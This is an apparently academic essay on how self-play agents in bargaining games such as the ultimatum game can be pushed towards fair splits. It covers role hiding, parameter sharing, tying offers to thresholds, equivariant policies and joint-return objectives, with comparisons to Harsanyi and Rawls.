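In the ultimatum game, an agent can always tell its role, because the proposer is asked for an offer and the responder is shown one. The return therefore still splits into one term for each role even if the word "proposer" is removed from the agent's observations. In most bargaining, agents can infer their roles to some degree. A seller who knows what the goods cost to make, or a player who always moves first, can identify its role without a label. If every game pairs one blue player with one red one, an agent that sees its opponent's label can also work out its own.

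An agent may be able to infer its role from a sequence of observations even if no single observation reveals it. Lee, Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained networks to control both paddles in Pong. They normally included a role indicator, an input specifying which player the network was controlling. Without it, almost every learning algorithm performed poorly, because the same ball position requires different moves from the left and right paddles. The exception was an algorithm with a *recurrent* network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It inferred which paddle it controlled from past observations, presumably from which one moved when it acted.

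In the Pong experiment, hiding the role worked only on a network without memory, which played badly as a result. A network with memory played well because it had recovered the role. Training rewarded it for doing so, and would do the same in any game where knowing the role raises the return.

Current language models also bring a record of past events into each decision. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in two arbitrarily named groups and let them divide points for ten rounds. Each agent then made one-off decisions about whether to keep points or give them to a member of either group. The group label alone produced about 2 points of favouritism out of 10. A history of earlier rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested.

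Some of the models continued to favour their own group when Chen hid the labels but left the names of individuals visible. A control that gave the same individuals new aliases indicated that the agents had been recognising them by name. GPT-6 Astra was an exception. It split evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live rounds of play, but it too responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history of groups favouring their own members. Nobody trained these agents on the game, so the study shows how identity can leak through a history but not whether or how self-play would teach agents to use that information.

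History can also create a role where there was none. If two role-blind copies with memory play the demand game several times, one may happen to demand 6 in an early game where the other demands 4. Both can then keep repeating the demand that worked, and each will be giving a best response, so the chance outcome of that early game now distinguishes them as an observed role would.

Training a separate policy for each role leaks the role in a different way. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues sometimes found that both groups had adopted the same tag, so agents couldn't tell the groups apart, but blue agents still demanded 6 from everyone and red agents demanded 4. The researchers call this outcome "aggressive blue". It was possible because agents copied tags from anyone but bargaining strategies only from their own group, so the two groups had in effect learned separate policies.

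The payoffs explain why this can last. A blue agent that demands 6 from everyone gets 6 from red opponents, who are about half of the population, and its fallback from the rest. On average, this is better than safely demanding 4 if the fallback is above about 2. A red agent gets 4 from everyone, and would average only about 2.5 if it demanded 5. Similarly, in self-play, a network used only for the strong role doesn't need a label to play that role, so hiding the role works only if the same policy has to play both sides.

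### When the same behaviour pays unequally

Hiding the role makes the agent play both sides the same way, but one side may still have a stronger position. In Pong, the right-hand player always serves first. Lee and colleagues describe this as a constant advantage, made larger because the winning side serves next, and they had to swap sides to compare algorithms properly. Two identical policies would presumably win at different rates from the two sides.

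The demand game shows the same problem if failed deals pay 3 in the strong role and 0 in the weak one. As long as role-blind copies all demand 5, no deal fails and the difference doesn't matter. If they instead settle on a mixture of 4 and 6, some deals fail. A failed deal now pays an agent 1.5 on average across the two roles, so high demands are less risky than before, and in equilibrium the policy demands 4 with probability 5/9 and 6 with probability 4/9. Both copies demand 6 in about one game in five. The strong role then gets 3 and the weak role gets nothing, so their overall averages are about 4.3 and 3.7, even though both roles use the same policy.

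Hiding roles can also hurt the side it is meant to protect. O'Connor discusses games in which two people have to do different jobs, such as earning money and looking after a household, and one of the jobs is better. Suppose the better job is worth 6, the other is worth 4, and both players get nothing if they choose the same one. With visible labels, blue can always take the better job and red the other. Role-blind copies have to choose at random. In equilibrium, each tries for the better job 60 per cent of the time, so they end up in different jobs in only 48 per cent of games. Each averages 2.4, which is less than the 4 red would get under the unequal convention.

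## Tying both roles to the same parameters

Hiding the role fails if the agent can infer its role from other clues. A more direct remedy is to let the agent know its role but give it only one number to use in both roles, so that whatever it learns as proposer also changes what it does as responder.

Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, tested this idea by simulating populations of 100 players. Each player had an offer *p* and a smallest acceptable offer *q*, both shares of the pie and initially random. In every generation, each player met every other player twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Players then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and their offspring inherited both numbers with a random error of at most 0.005.

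When *p* and *q* could change separately, both fell towards zero but never quite reached it, because copying errors kept some variety in the thresholds. The average offer stayed close to the highest threshold in the population, since a proposer loses far more from a rejected offer than from a slightly generous one. Page and Nowak then reran the simulation with players who had to offer exactly the smallest share they would accept, so *p* always equalled *q*. The average of this shared value settled close to one half.

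Both simulations used the same population size, copying errors and reproduction rule. Players reproduced according to their own payoff, and nobody gained from the other side doing well. Tying the two roles together was therefore enough to move the outcome from nearly nothing to nearly half.

Tying a player's offer, *p*, to its acceptance threshold, *q*, favors an even split by limiting which alternatives the player can try. An untied player can lower its threshold without changing its offer, and this change undermines an even split in an ordinary population. A tied player who accepts less must also offer less, and some of its offers then fail. The tie does not itself require an even split, since a player who offers 1 out of 10 and accepts 1 also satisfies it. Page and Nowak point out that *p* equals *q* in every equilibrium of the ordinary ultimatum game.

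### Why the tied number rises to a half

Suppose two tied players are splitting a pie of 10, and each uses one number as both the offer they make and the lowest offer they accept. If their numbers are 2 and 3, the offer of 3 is accepted and the offer of 2 is refused. Only one of their two games ends in a deal, and it gives 7 to the player with the higher number and 3 to the other. If their numbers are 7 and 8, the only deal gives 2 to the player with the higher number and 8 to the other. So the player with the higher number earns more if that number is below 5, and the other player earns more if it is above 5.

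Page and Nowak turn this into an equation for a whole population. They measure the pie as 1 and assume that the players' numbers are spread evenly over a narrow band of width ε, centred on *p*. Consider a player whose own number is *x*, somewhere in the band. As proposer, it reaches a deal with everybody whose number is below *x* and keeps 1 − *x* each time. As responder, it accepts the offers of everybody whose number is above *x*. Its average payoff from playing both roles is

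E(*x*) = (1/ε) [ (1 − *x*)(*x* − *p* + ε/2) + ∫ *y* d*y* ], with *y* running from *x* to *p* + ε/2

Differentiating with respect to *x* and then setting *x* = *p* gives the effect of a slightly higher number on a typical player:

dE/d*x* = (1 − *p*)/ε − *p*/ε − 1/2

Each term is one effect of the player raising its number. The player wins extra deals as proposer, worth 1 − *p* each, but loses deals as responder, worth *p* each, because it now refuses some offers it used to accept. It also gives away slightly more in the half of its proposals that were already succeeding.

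For example, suppose the numbers in the population run from 1.5 to 2.5 out of 10, and a player raises its own from 2 to 2.1. Another tenth of the responders now accept its offer, so it gains about 0.8. It also rejects another tenth of the offers it receives, losing about 0.2, and gives an extra 0.1 to the half of responders who would have accepted anyway, losing 0.05. The net gain is about 0.55. In a population centred on 7, raising the number from 7 to 7.1 would gain 0.3 and lose 0.75.

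Page and Nowak assume that the population's average moves in the direction that raises payoffs, at a speed proportional to the slope. Multiplying by ε only changes the unit of time, so the equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = 1 − 2*p* − ε/2

The average stops moving at *p* = 1/2 − ε/4, which is just under half if the band is narrow. With ε = 0.1, *p* is 0.475.

In the untied game, the same pressures act on separate numbers. The gain from winning deals as proposer pushes up only *p*, and the loss from refusing deals as responder pushes down only *q*. Offers rise just enough to clear the thresholds, then proposers cut their offers until they meet the thresholds again. Each time they meet, the thresholds fall a little further. Page and Nowak show that this cycle drives both numbers towards zero. When *p* and *q* are equal, the pressure on a tied number is exactly the sum of the two separate pressures.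 The tie adds no new incentive, but it makes what a player gains in one role count against what it loses in the other, which random roles alone fail to do.

The result also depends on some variety among the players. If everybody has the same tied number, a player who moves away from it in either direction loses one of its two deals, so any value is a strict equilibrium. An agent that trained only against unvarying copies of itself could therefore stay at 9 to 1 even with a perfect tie. In self-play, agents' random exploration would presumably supply the variety. Too much variety lowers the outcome, however. If the opponents' numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best tied number is 3⅓.

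### When only some players are tied

Page and Nowak remark at the end of their paper that evolution leads to fairness even if only a small fraction of players offer what they would accept. *Effects of empathy on the evolution of fairness in group-structured populations* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2019) reports that a follow-up study by Page and Nowak found this holds in a population where anybody can meet anybody, but that natural selection does not favour the tie between offer and acceptance if players can inherit or lose it. This fits the payoffs, since an untied player who makes the same offers as a tied one but accepts anything never earns less and sometimes earns more. Somebody outside the game, such as a designer, therefore has to keep the tie in place.

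Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of tied players from none to all. In their simulations, 50 players lived in nine groups and bargained in both roles with everyone in their own group. Each newborn usually copied its parent but sometimes received a random strategy, and a set fraction of these random strategies were tied. When newborns received random strategies 10 per cent of the time, average offers and thresholds moved closer to half as the tied fraction grew. At 40 per cent, tied players lowered the average offer and raised the average threshold.

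The reversal happens because a constant flow of random newcomers makes refusals common. The players who do best then make high offers, which most responders accept, and have low thresholds, so they accept most offers themselves. Only untied players can combine the two.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the averages in such models can mislead. Newcomers whose offers are drawn from anywhere between 0 and 1 offer half on average, so they pull the population towards an even split whatever selection favours. When Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt a similar model so that mutations changed a player's offer and threshold by at most 0.1, both stayed low unless selection was even weaker. They make the same objection to the model by Gale and colleagues, in which errors kept offers above the minimum. Zhang and colleagues also draw newcomers from the whole range,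 so how close their populations get to half is weak evidence about the effect of the tie. Their comparison between tied and untied populations with the same mutation rate is more informative, because newcomers pull both equally. Page and Nowak largely avoid the problem by using very small copying errors.

In one kind of model, offers and acceptance thresholds become nearly equal without being tied. Iranzo, Floría and colleagues (2012), in *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game*, placed 2,500 players on networks where each bargained with only a few neighbours. Roles were random in every game, and players then tended to copy neighbours who had earned more. Although *p* and *q* could vary independently, thresholds settled just below offers, and both stayed well above zero. The same happened, at somewhat lower values, when the researchers reshuffled neighbours after each round.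 Offers fell as the number of partners per round grew, consistent with the low offers others have found in fully mixed populations.

Iranzo and colleagues name random role assignment as one of two conditions for this result, the other being that each player meets only a few others. This need not contradict the argument that random roles do nothing for fairness, because here they kept players imitating one another without making anyone weigh one role against the other. In a version without random roles, every player proposed once and responded once to each neighbour. Players with many neighbours then earned so much that they tended to keep their initial strategies. Their neighbours copied them, and strategies stopped changing while the population still held many different ones. Random roles added luck to the payoffs, so even well-connected players sometimes did worse than a neighbour and copied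 that neighbour's strategy.

The small number of partners probably explains more of the generosity. Players in this model compare themselves with the people they have just bargained with, so a responder gains a relative advantage by refusing 1 out of 10, because it loses 1 while its rival loses 9. A learner that maximises its own return does not benefit from that advantage. Iranzo and colleagues note that players who learn by best response or reinforcement learning might behave differently from players who imitate.

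### One network with a role indicator

In machine learning, parameter sharing usually means training one neural network to play every role. This looks like the same remedy, because every game an agent plays as proposer changes the parameters it will use as responder. It is already standard. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) observe that basic self-play in competitive games is the same as full parameter sharing with a role indicator like the one in the Pong experiment.

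Terry and colleagues prove that such a network loses nothing by being shared. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that no two agents can ever receive the same observation. The observation then reveals which agent is acting. A single policy can identify the agent from the observation and do whatever that agent's own policy would have done. For each agent, the result is exactly the same as having a separate policy.
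2. If some observations could reach more than one agent, attach the agent's number to each of them. The observation ω becomes (ω, 1) for agent 1 and (ω, 2) for agent 2. The game works as before, but the agents no longer have any observations in common.
3. The first step therefore applies to every game. In particular, if each agent has a best separate policy, one shared policy can reproduce all of them.

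The roles can even have different actions. In an ultimatum game with ten possible offers, the proposer has ten choices and the responder has two. Terry and colleagues handle this by giving the network enough outputs for the role with more actions and ignoring the extra outputs when it plays the other role.

A shared network that observes its role can therefore learn any combination of offer and threshold that two separate networks could learn. Page and Nowak's players could not, because each had to use the same number in both roles. Sharing parameters does not tie the roles together if a role indicator lets the agent behave differently in each.

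A network with two parameters shows how roles can share a parameter without being tied together. Let the role indicator *r* be 1 for the proposer and 0 for the responder, and let the network output *a* + *br*. The threshold is then *q* = *a* and the offer is *p* = *a* + *b*, so both roles use *a*. If *b* is fixed at zero, this is Page and Nowak's tied player. If *b* can change, only games played as proposer affect it, and training adjusts it until the proposer gains nothing on average from raising or lowering its offer. Games in both roles affect *a*, but once *b* has adjusted, the proposer games have no average effect on *a*, while the responder games push it down. The offer follows the threshold towards zero, as it does with two separate numbers. Because *b* only has to be large enough for offers to clear the thresholds, the agent can look almost perfectly tied throughout the decline.

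The theorem concerns what a network can represent, but training does not always find that solution. Terry and colleagues tested several ways of marking the agent's identity on the network's input images, such as adding a checkered pattern or an inverted copy of the image. In a game where bankers and prospectors do different jobs, the best settings marked the agent's type with an extra layer that was entirely black or white, and they scored 40.1. The best score with any other kind of marking was 12.2. In another game, where two identical agents work together, six of the ten best settings had no indicator. A badly presented indicator may therefore leave two roles partly tied by accident, but the resulting agent plays badly.

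### How strongly shared networks tie roles in practice

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) measured how well a shared network can learn different behaviour for different agents. In their simplest task, each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour, but cannot see what that colour is. Agents with separate networks learn this easily, because each network only has to learn to go to one place. A shared network cannot solve the task without an indicator of which agent it is controlling, and instead learns to send every agent to a compromise position. With the indicator, it has all the information it needs.

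The table gives the total return of all agents, where values closer to zero are better. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between the first two return columns that the indicator closed.

| Task | Separate networks | Shared, no indicator | Shared, with indicator | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | 93% |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, equal groups | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | 86% |
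| 30 agents, 5 colours, unequal groups | −388 | −1,339 | −722 | 65% |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, equal groups, each colour with its own kind of observation | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | 46% |

So sharing parameters does make it harder for agents to behave differently, especially when they have more behaviours to learn or observe different things. Agents in the ultimatum game do observe different things, since the responder sees an offer and the proposer does not. But the basic task with three colours requires more distinct behaviours than two roles do, and the indicator still closed nearly all of the gap there.

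To test whether the shared network was too small, Christianos and colleagues widened its layers as they added colours, from 128 units for one colour to 401 for eight. The network still did not learn the tasks. They conjecture that what it learns for one agent interferes with what it has learned for the others.

*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a single policy that has to behave differently in successive phases of a task. The policy did worse as the number of phases increased, and neither a wider nor a deeper network closed the gap to a set of separate policies. A network with eight layers did worse than one with six. The paper also attributes the problem to training rather than capacity, but its measurements do not support interference as the main cause. As the number of phases grew from 2 to 20, the similarity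 between updates fell from 0.675 to 0.195, close to the value expected if the updates for different phases were unrelated rather than opposed.

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect fairness. Page and Nowak's tie works because a player who lowers its threshold has to lower its offer by the same amount. If updates for the two roles interfere, the agent plays both roles worse, but it need not apply the same standard in them. If the updates are unrelated, learning may be slow, but the offer and the threshold can still move separately.

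Relying on an accidental tie is also risky in practice, because researchers treat it as a defect and are working to remove it. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, write that fully shared networks often collapse into uniform behaviour. In their method, agents share most of the network's structure, but each learns its own weighting of the shared components. *R3DM* (2025) keeps the parameters shared and adds rewards that encourage agents in different roles to follow different paths. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five ways agents can differ and adjust parameter sharing accordingly. These methods are meant to improve performance, and in a bargaining game with visible roles, getting better at maximising one's own return includes exploiting the strong role.

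In the closest evidence from bargaining, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model to haggle using the same added parameters in both roles, and it still learned to push prices in opposite directions.

### What would have to carry over between roles

A shared network might also tie the roles together by generalising something it learned in one role to the other. Whether this leads to an even split depends on what carries over.

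If the network learns to offer what it would accept, it ties the two roles together as Page and Nowak do. Carrying a general toughness from one role to the other would also work, provided that the agent claims the same share for itself in both. Two copies then face the same problem as role-blind copies in the demand game, where claims above 5 destroy deals and a player can safely raise a claim below 5.

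A looser link between the roles is not enough to keep offers fair. Suppose each player accepts anything that is at least nine-tenths of what it would offer itself. When everybody offers 5, everybody accepts 4.5, so a player can cut its offer to 4.9 without risking a refusal. Its own threshold drops to 4.41, which does not reduce its payoff. Once the others have done the same, players can cut their offers again. If the offers are spread over a band 0.2 wide, this continues until they reach about 0.9. The two roles are strictly linked throughout, and a check of any agent's behaviour would show that its demands nearly match its offers, but the proposer ends up with more than nine-tenths of the pie.

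Generalisation in a real network is likely to be at least this loose. None of the shared-network experiments described here measured how much a change in an agent's offers shifts its threshold, so the size of any such effect in bargaining is unknown. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' result suggests that the effect is too small to stop a language model from treating the two sides of a sale differently.

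### Making the agents interchangeable

A stricter approach shares the parameters and gives the network no indicator of which agent it is controlling. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, used it to spread successes more evenly within a team. They trained three pursuers to catch a simulated evader. They kept the evader's speed at 1.0 and lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 practice chases. Pursuers slower than the evader cannot catch it by running straight at it, so they have to cooperate.

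These pursuers developed roles during play without being assigned any. When each pursuer had its own network and a capture rewarded the whole team, two of them learned to drive the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. This worked well even when the pursuers were only half as fast as the evader. All three received the same training reward, so the inequality that Grupen and colleagues measured was in who got credit for a capture, rather than a conflict over payoffs like the one in the ultimatum game.

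In another condition, each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures. Performance fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, and between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6 the captures also became less evenly divided among the pursuers. Grupen and colleagues explain that only one pursuer was still succeeding, while the others never received a positive reward and gradually lost the ability to catch anything. This kind of inequality would be hard to sustain if the pursuers shared a single network, because they would all learn from each capture.

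To even out the captures, Grupen and colleagues required the team's policy to be *equivariant*, which means that if two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. Giving all the pursuers the same parameters achieves this, because each then reacts to a given position in the same way. The researchers define a team as exactly fair if the allocation of rewards is statistically independent of the agents' identities, and they prove that an equivariant team is fair in this sense. Since the pursuers are identical, swapping their positions and actions also swaps their outcomes. Every chase is therefore as likely as the same chase with two pursuers exchanged, so each pursuer has the same chance of any given reward.

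The proof requires that the agents be identical in everything that affects their performance, such as their top speed. It also requires that their positions be exchangeable, so that no agent is more likely than another to start in a good place. (The proof takes starting states to be uniformly distributed.)

In the experiments, the constraint spread captures evenly over the three pursuers, but in any single chase decided by one pursuer, only that pursuer gets the credit. The theorem guarantees equal expected returns, which random roles in self-play already provide. A shared policy that offers 1 as proposer and accepts 1 as responder meets all of the theorem's conditions if the role counts as part of an agent's position. The two copies are identical, a fair coin makes their positions exchangeable, and swapping their roles swaps their actions. Each copy is equally likely to get 9 or 1, so the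 policy is exactly fair by this definition, even though every game ends in a 9-to-1 split. If one agent were always the proposer, the positions would not be exchangeable and the theorem would not apply.

The constraint can also hurt performance. When the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9, the equivariant team's capture rate dropped much faster than the unconstrained team's. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fixed roles, since a team cannot designate one member as the catcher if all members have to respond alike. How much performance suffers depends on the task. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) proves that it depends specifically on the curvature of the functions that combine the agents' individual efforts into a team reward.

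Grupen and colleagues also tried a softer version, in which the pursuers keep separate networks but receive a penalty, weighted by λ, when their actions differ from their teammates'. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team kept its capture rate up until the pursuers' speed fell to 0.7, though captures were slightly less even. With λ at 1, it did worse than under the hard constraint. As long as the pursuers' speed was above about 0.8, making captures more even lowered the capture rate little or not at all.

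A similar penalty could act directly on the gap between offer and threshold. In the two-parameter network, a penalty on *b* would stop the proposer's pressure from averaging out completely, and the remaining pressure would hold *a* up against the responder's pressure. The split would then settle between the minimum offer and one half, closer to half with a heavier penalty.

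## Choosing one policy for both roles before the roles are known

A designer can change how training chooses the policy while still letting the agent see its role and behave differently in each one. In ordinary self-play, the learner improves its own return against a copy that it treats as fixed. The alternative is to choose one policy for every copy before the roles are known, and to judge it by the *joint return*, which is the sum or average of both roles' payoffs. This is the closest training comes to a choice behind a veil of ignorance. Choosing early makes no difference to an agent that still treats its opponent's policy as fixed, whereas the joint choice changes both copies at once.

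### Two ways to score the same change

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the average payoff, over a fair coin toss for the roles, of an agent that uses policy *x* against a copy that uses policy *y*. Suppose for simplicity that a policy is a single number, such as the size of an offer. An ordinary learner starts with both copies at *x* and follows the slope

∂*u*/∂*x*, evaluated at *y* = *x*

which is the effect of changing only its own policy. The joint choice follows the slope

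d*u*(*x*, *x*)/d*x* = ∂*u*/∂*x* + ∂*u*/∂*y*, evaluated at *y* = *x*

which is the effect of changing both. The additional term is what an agent gains or loses when its copy changes. Since the copies are interchangeable, it is also what the agent's own change does to its copy.

In the ultimatum game, as long as responders accept, raising the offer by one unit lowers the agent's average return by ½, because it proposes half the time. The own-return slope is therefore −½. If its copy makes the same change, the agent gets the ½ back as responder, so the joint slope is 0.

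In self-play with a shared network, every update changes every copy, but the learner calculates the update as if only one copy would change, so it does not make a joint choice. It credits its actions as proposer with the proposer's payoff and its actions as responder with the responder's payoff, which leaves ∂*u*/∂*y* out of the calculation. A designer can include this term by rewarding both copies with the sum of the two payoffs in each game. Each copy then maximises *u*(*x*, *y*) + *u*(*y*, *x*), and the slope of that sum, with the other copy held fixed, equals the joint slope.

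The objective can also affect how well self-play works. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) compares self-play between language models under different objectives and reports minimal improvement in the strictly competitive setting, where the models tended to overfit.

### A game where helping pays on average

Suppose that the player in the strong role can pay 1 to give the player in the weak role 3, and that the weak role has no decision to make. If *x* is the probability that the agent helps when it is strong, and *y* is the same probability for its copy, then

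*u*(*x*, *y*) = −½*x* + (3/2)*y*

| | Copy helps when strong | Copy never helps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps when strong | 1 | −0.5 |
| Agent never helps | 1.5 | 0 |

The table shows the agent's average payoff, which has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the copy does, the agent earns half a unit more by not helping, yet both earn more if both help than if neither does. The own-return slope is −½ everywhere, so ordinary self-play ends with nobody helping and an average payoff of 0. The joint slope is −½ + 3/2 = +1, so the joint choice is always to help, which gives each copy an average payoff of 1.

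Once the coin flip has assigned the roles, the agent in the strong role gains 1 by abandoning the plan. It risks nothing, because its copy has no move in this game and the two may never meet again.

### Choosing as if some copies will follow

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, studied preferences that lie between the two objectives. Their *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ) *u*(*x*, *y*) + κ *u*(*x*, *x*)

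where the weight κ runs from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (doing what would be best if everybody did the same). The slope at *y* = *x* is ∂*u*/∂*x* + κ ∂*u*/∂*y*. In the helping game this is −½ + (3/2)κ, so the agent helps if κ is above one third.

They also derive the value of κ that evolution favors if it selects preferences by the payoffs they lead to and individuals can't see each other's preferences. This value equals the *index of assortativity*, which measures how much more likely individuals of a rare type are than everyone else to meet someone of that type. The index is 0 if partners meet entirely at random, in which case evolution favors self-interest, and 1 if each type only meets itself.

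Self-play has an index of 0, even though the agent always meets itself, because each update tests a slightly changed policy against an unchanged opponent. If a designer instead played each candidate policy against itself and kept the highest scorer, the index would be 1, and the helping policy would win with a score of 1 to 0.

The same threshold matters to a company deciding whether to deploy a helping policy. If a fraction *s* of its agent's opponents run the same policy and the rest never help, helping changes the agent's average payoff by −½ + (3/2)*s*. Helping therefore raises the average payoff only if more than a third of the opponents run the same policy.

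In *Universalization and altruism*, Laslier (2021) applied the mixture to role games. He proved that whenever two copies with weight κ are in equilibrium before roles are drawn, their behaviour is also an equilibrium between altruists who know their roles and value each other's payoffs at κ times their own. If an agent changes only what it does in the strong role, this affects its payoff in that role and, to the extent κ that its copy changes too, its payoff in the weak role. It therefore chooses the action that maximises the strong role's payoff plus κ times the weak role's payoff, as an altruist in the strong role would.

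The converse is false, as Laslier shows with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 2.5 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players defect and value each other's payoffs at 0.6. A player who switched to cooperating would score 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 1.6, so neither switches. An agent with κ = 0.6 that chooses a plan for both roles can consider cooperating in both at once. That scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, against 1 for defecting, so the agent stops defecting. Choosing for both roles together can therefore avoid some bad outcomes that altruism alone cannot.

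Laslier also finds that the veil makes no difference when players already value each other's payoffs, since they reach the same equilibria whether they plan before roles are drawn or act afterward.

### Why a larger total need not mean an equal split

The joint return is the total that the two roles receive. In the ultimatum game, every accepted offer averages 5 per copy, so an even split and a 9 to 1 split score the same. Choosing one policy for both roles removes the incentive to lower offers but adds no incentive to split evenly, so chance or the starting point of training determines which split the policy learns.

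In the helping game, the joint choice makes each game less equal. Without help both roles get 0, and with help the strong role gets −1 and the weak role gets 3. If the strong role had started 4 ahead, helping would have left both with 3. The joint return rises by 2 in both cases. It would also rise by 2 if the weak role gave up 1 so that the strong role gained 3, so a policy chosen for its joint return would do that too.

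A designer who wants equality has to put it into the objective. One way is to use a *concave* utility function, in which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose utility is the square root of a player's share of a pie of size 1. An equal split is then worth √0.5 ≈ 0.707 to each copy on average, while a 9-to-1 split is worth ½(√0.9 + √0.1) ≈ 0.632. Maximizing average utility leads to an equal split of a fixed pie under any strictly concave utility function, and so does maximizing the worse-off role's share.

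Concave utility does not by itself make ordinary self-play fairer. A proposer whose reward is the square root of its share still prefers 0.9 to 0.5, because the square root rises with the share. Concavity favors equal splits only if the same objective also includes what the other role receives.

### Harsanyi and Rawls on the price of equality

Harsanyi and Rawls put people behind a similar veil of ignorance but gave them different rules for choosing. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) defends maximising expected utility. With two roles assigned by a fair coin, this means maximising the joint return, measured in utility. Rawls has people use the *maximin* rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. For income and wealth, this leads to his *difference principle*, under which inequalities must benefit the least advantaged most.

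If utility is concave, Harsanyi's rule and maximin both divide a fixed pie equally, but they differ in how much of the pie they would sacrifice for an equal split. With square-root utility, a 9-to-1 split of the whole pie gives the same average utility as an equal split of 0.8 of it. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore sacrifice up to a fifth of the pie to avoid the 9-to-1 split. A maximin chooser would sacrifice up to four-fifths, since an equal split of anything above 0.2 gives the worse-off player more than 0.1. If utility equals the share itself, Harsanyi's chooser wouldn't sacrifice anything.

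A designer who applies maximin to a single round of the helping game would rule out helping, because the worst payoff is −1 with help and 0 without. The same designer would require helping if maximin were applied to each copy's average over many rounds, because every copy then averages 1. So the designer also has to decide whether the worst-off party is the weaker player in each game or the agent with the lowest lifetime average. If roles keep rotating, the second definition allows a 9-to-1 split.

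Harsanyi attacked maximin with similarly small-scale examples. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the second patient gets the drug, although it would do far more good for the first. Rawls replied that maximin was meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for decisions like a doctor's. Harsanyi answered that one could restate the example as a national policy for allocating medical care.

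Rawls did not think maximin was right for most uncertain choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended it for choosing the basis of a society because that choice is final, it shapes all of a person's prospects, and some of the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could accept. These reasons apply poorly to self-play, where an agent knows the odds and is randomly assigned a role again in the next game. They apply better to whoever interacts with a deployed agent, since that party may be in the weak role permanently.

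Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they hold different moral ideals, not because of a technical dispute about decision theory. On this reading, a designer can't decide how much weight to give the weak role by working out what a rational agent would choose behind the veil, because that choice depends on the moral ideal the designer builds into it.

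### Teams in which everybody gets the same payoff

When all the players share one payoff, a joint choice needs no enforcement. Emmons and colleagues prove this for teams whose members are interchangeable. Suppose all members use the same policy, and no small change they all make together would raise the team's payoff. Then no member can raise it by changing policy alone, even with a large change, so the policy is an equilibrium.

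Comparing the two slopes explains part of the result. If both players always receive the same payoff, then *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*y*, *x*), and the agent's own change has the same effect as its copy's. The joint slope is then twice the own-return slope, so both slopes are zero at the same point.

For large changes, Emmons and colleagues use a different argument. Suppose one member could raise the team's payoff by switching to some other action. If every member takes that action with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behaves as before, the chance that exactly one switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any damage from simultaneous ones, so the team would gain from a small change that everybody makes. This contradicts the assumption that no such change helps.

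Their example of choosing behind the veil has two robots that want a resource only one can use. Each robot is equally likely to have a high need, which makes the resource worth 6 to it, or a low need, which makes it worth 4, and it sees only its own need. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If one is aggressive, that one gets it, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. Both robots care about the total value to the team. Under the best shared plan, a robot with low need is always cautious, and a robot with high need is aggressive one time in six. This averages about 5.04. (The paper gives 4.28, but its sum counts every game between two cautious robots as worth 4, even when one or both have a high need.)

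The plan fails if each robot values only its own use of the resource, even if the robots, their information and the veil stay the same. If the other robot is cautious, aggression always secures the resource, while caution secures it half the time. If the other is aggressive, neither choice secures it. Aggression is therefore better at either level of need, unless the other robot is certain to be aggressive, in which case the choice makes no difference. The only equilibrium in which both robots use the same policy is for both always to be aggressive, which destroys the resource every time.

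A slight conflict of interest does little harm. Emmons and colleagues show that if every payoff is within ε of a common one, a member that deviates from the plan can gain at most 2ε. The conflict in the helping game is much larger. When one copy helps and the other doesn't, the helper averages −0.5 and the other averages 1.5, each a full unit from the common value of 0.5. The theorem therefore limits a deviator's gain only to 2, while the actual gain is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because making its payoffs common would destroy its essential structure.

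The theorem also extends to several teams that compete with each other. No member of a team can then gain by deviating alone, but the conflict between the teams remains. For example, taxis with one owner might share work smoothly and still bargain as hard as they can with passengers.

### What could hold an agent to the plan

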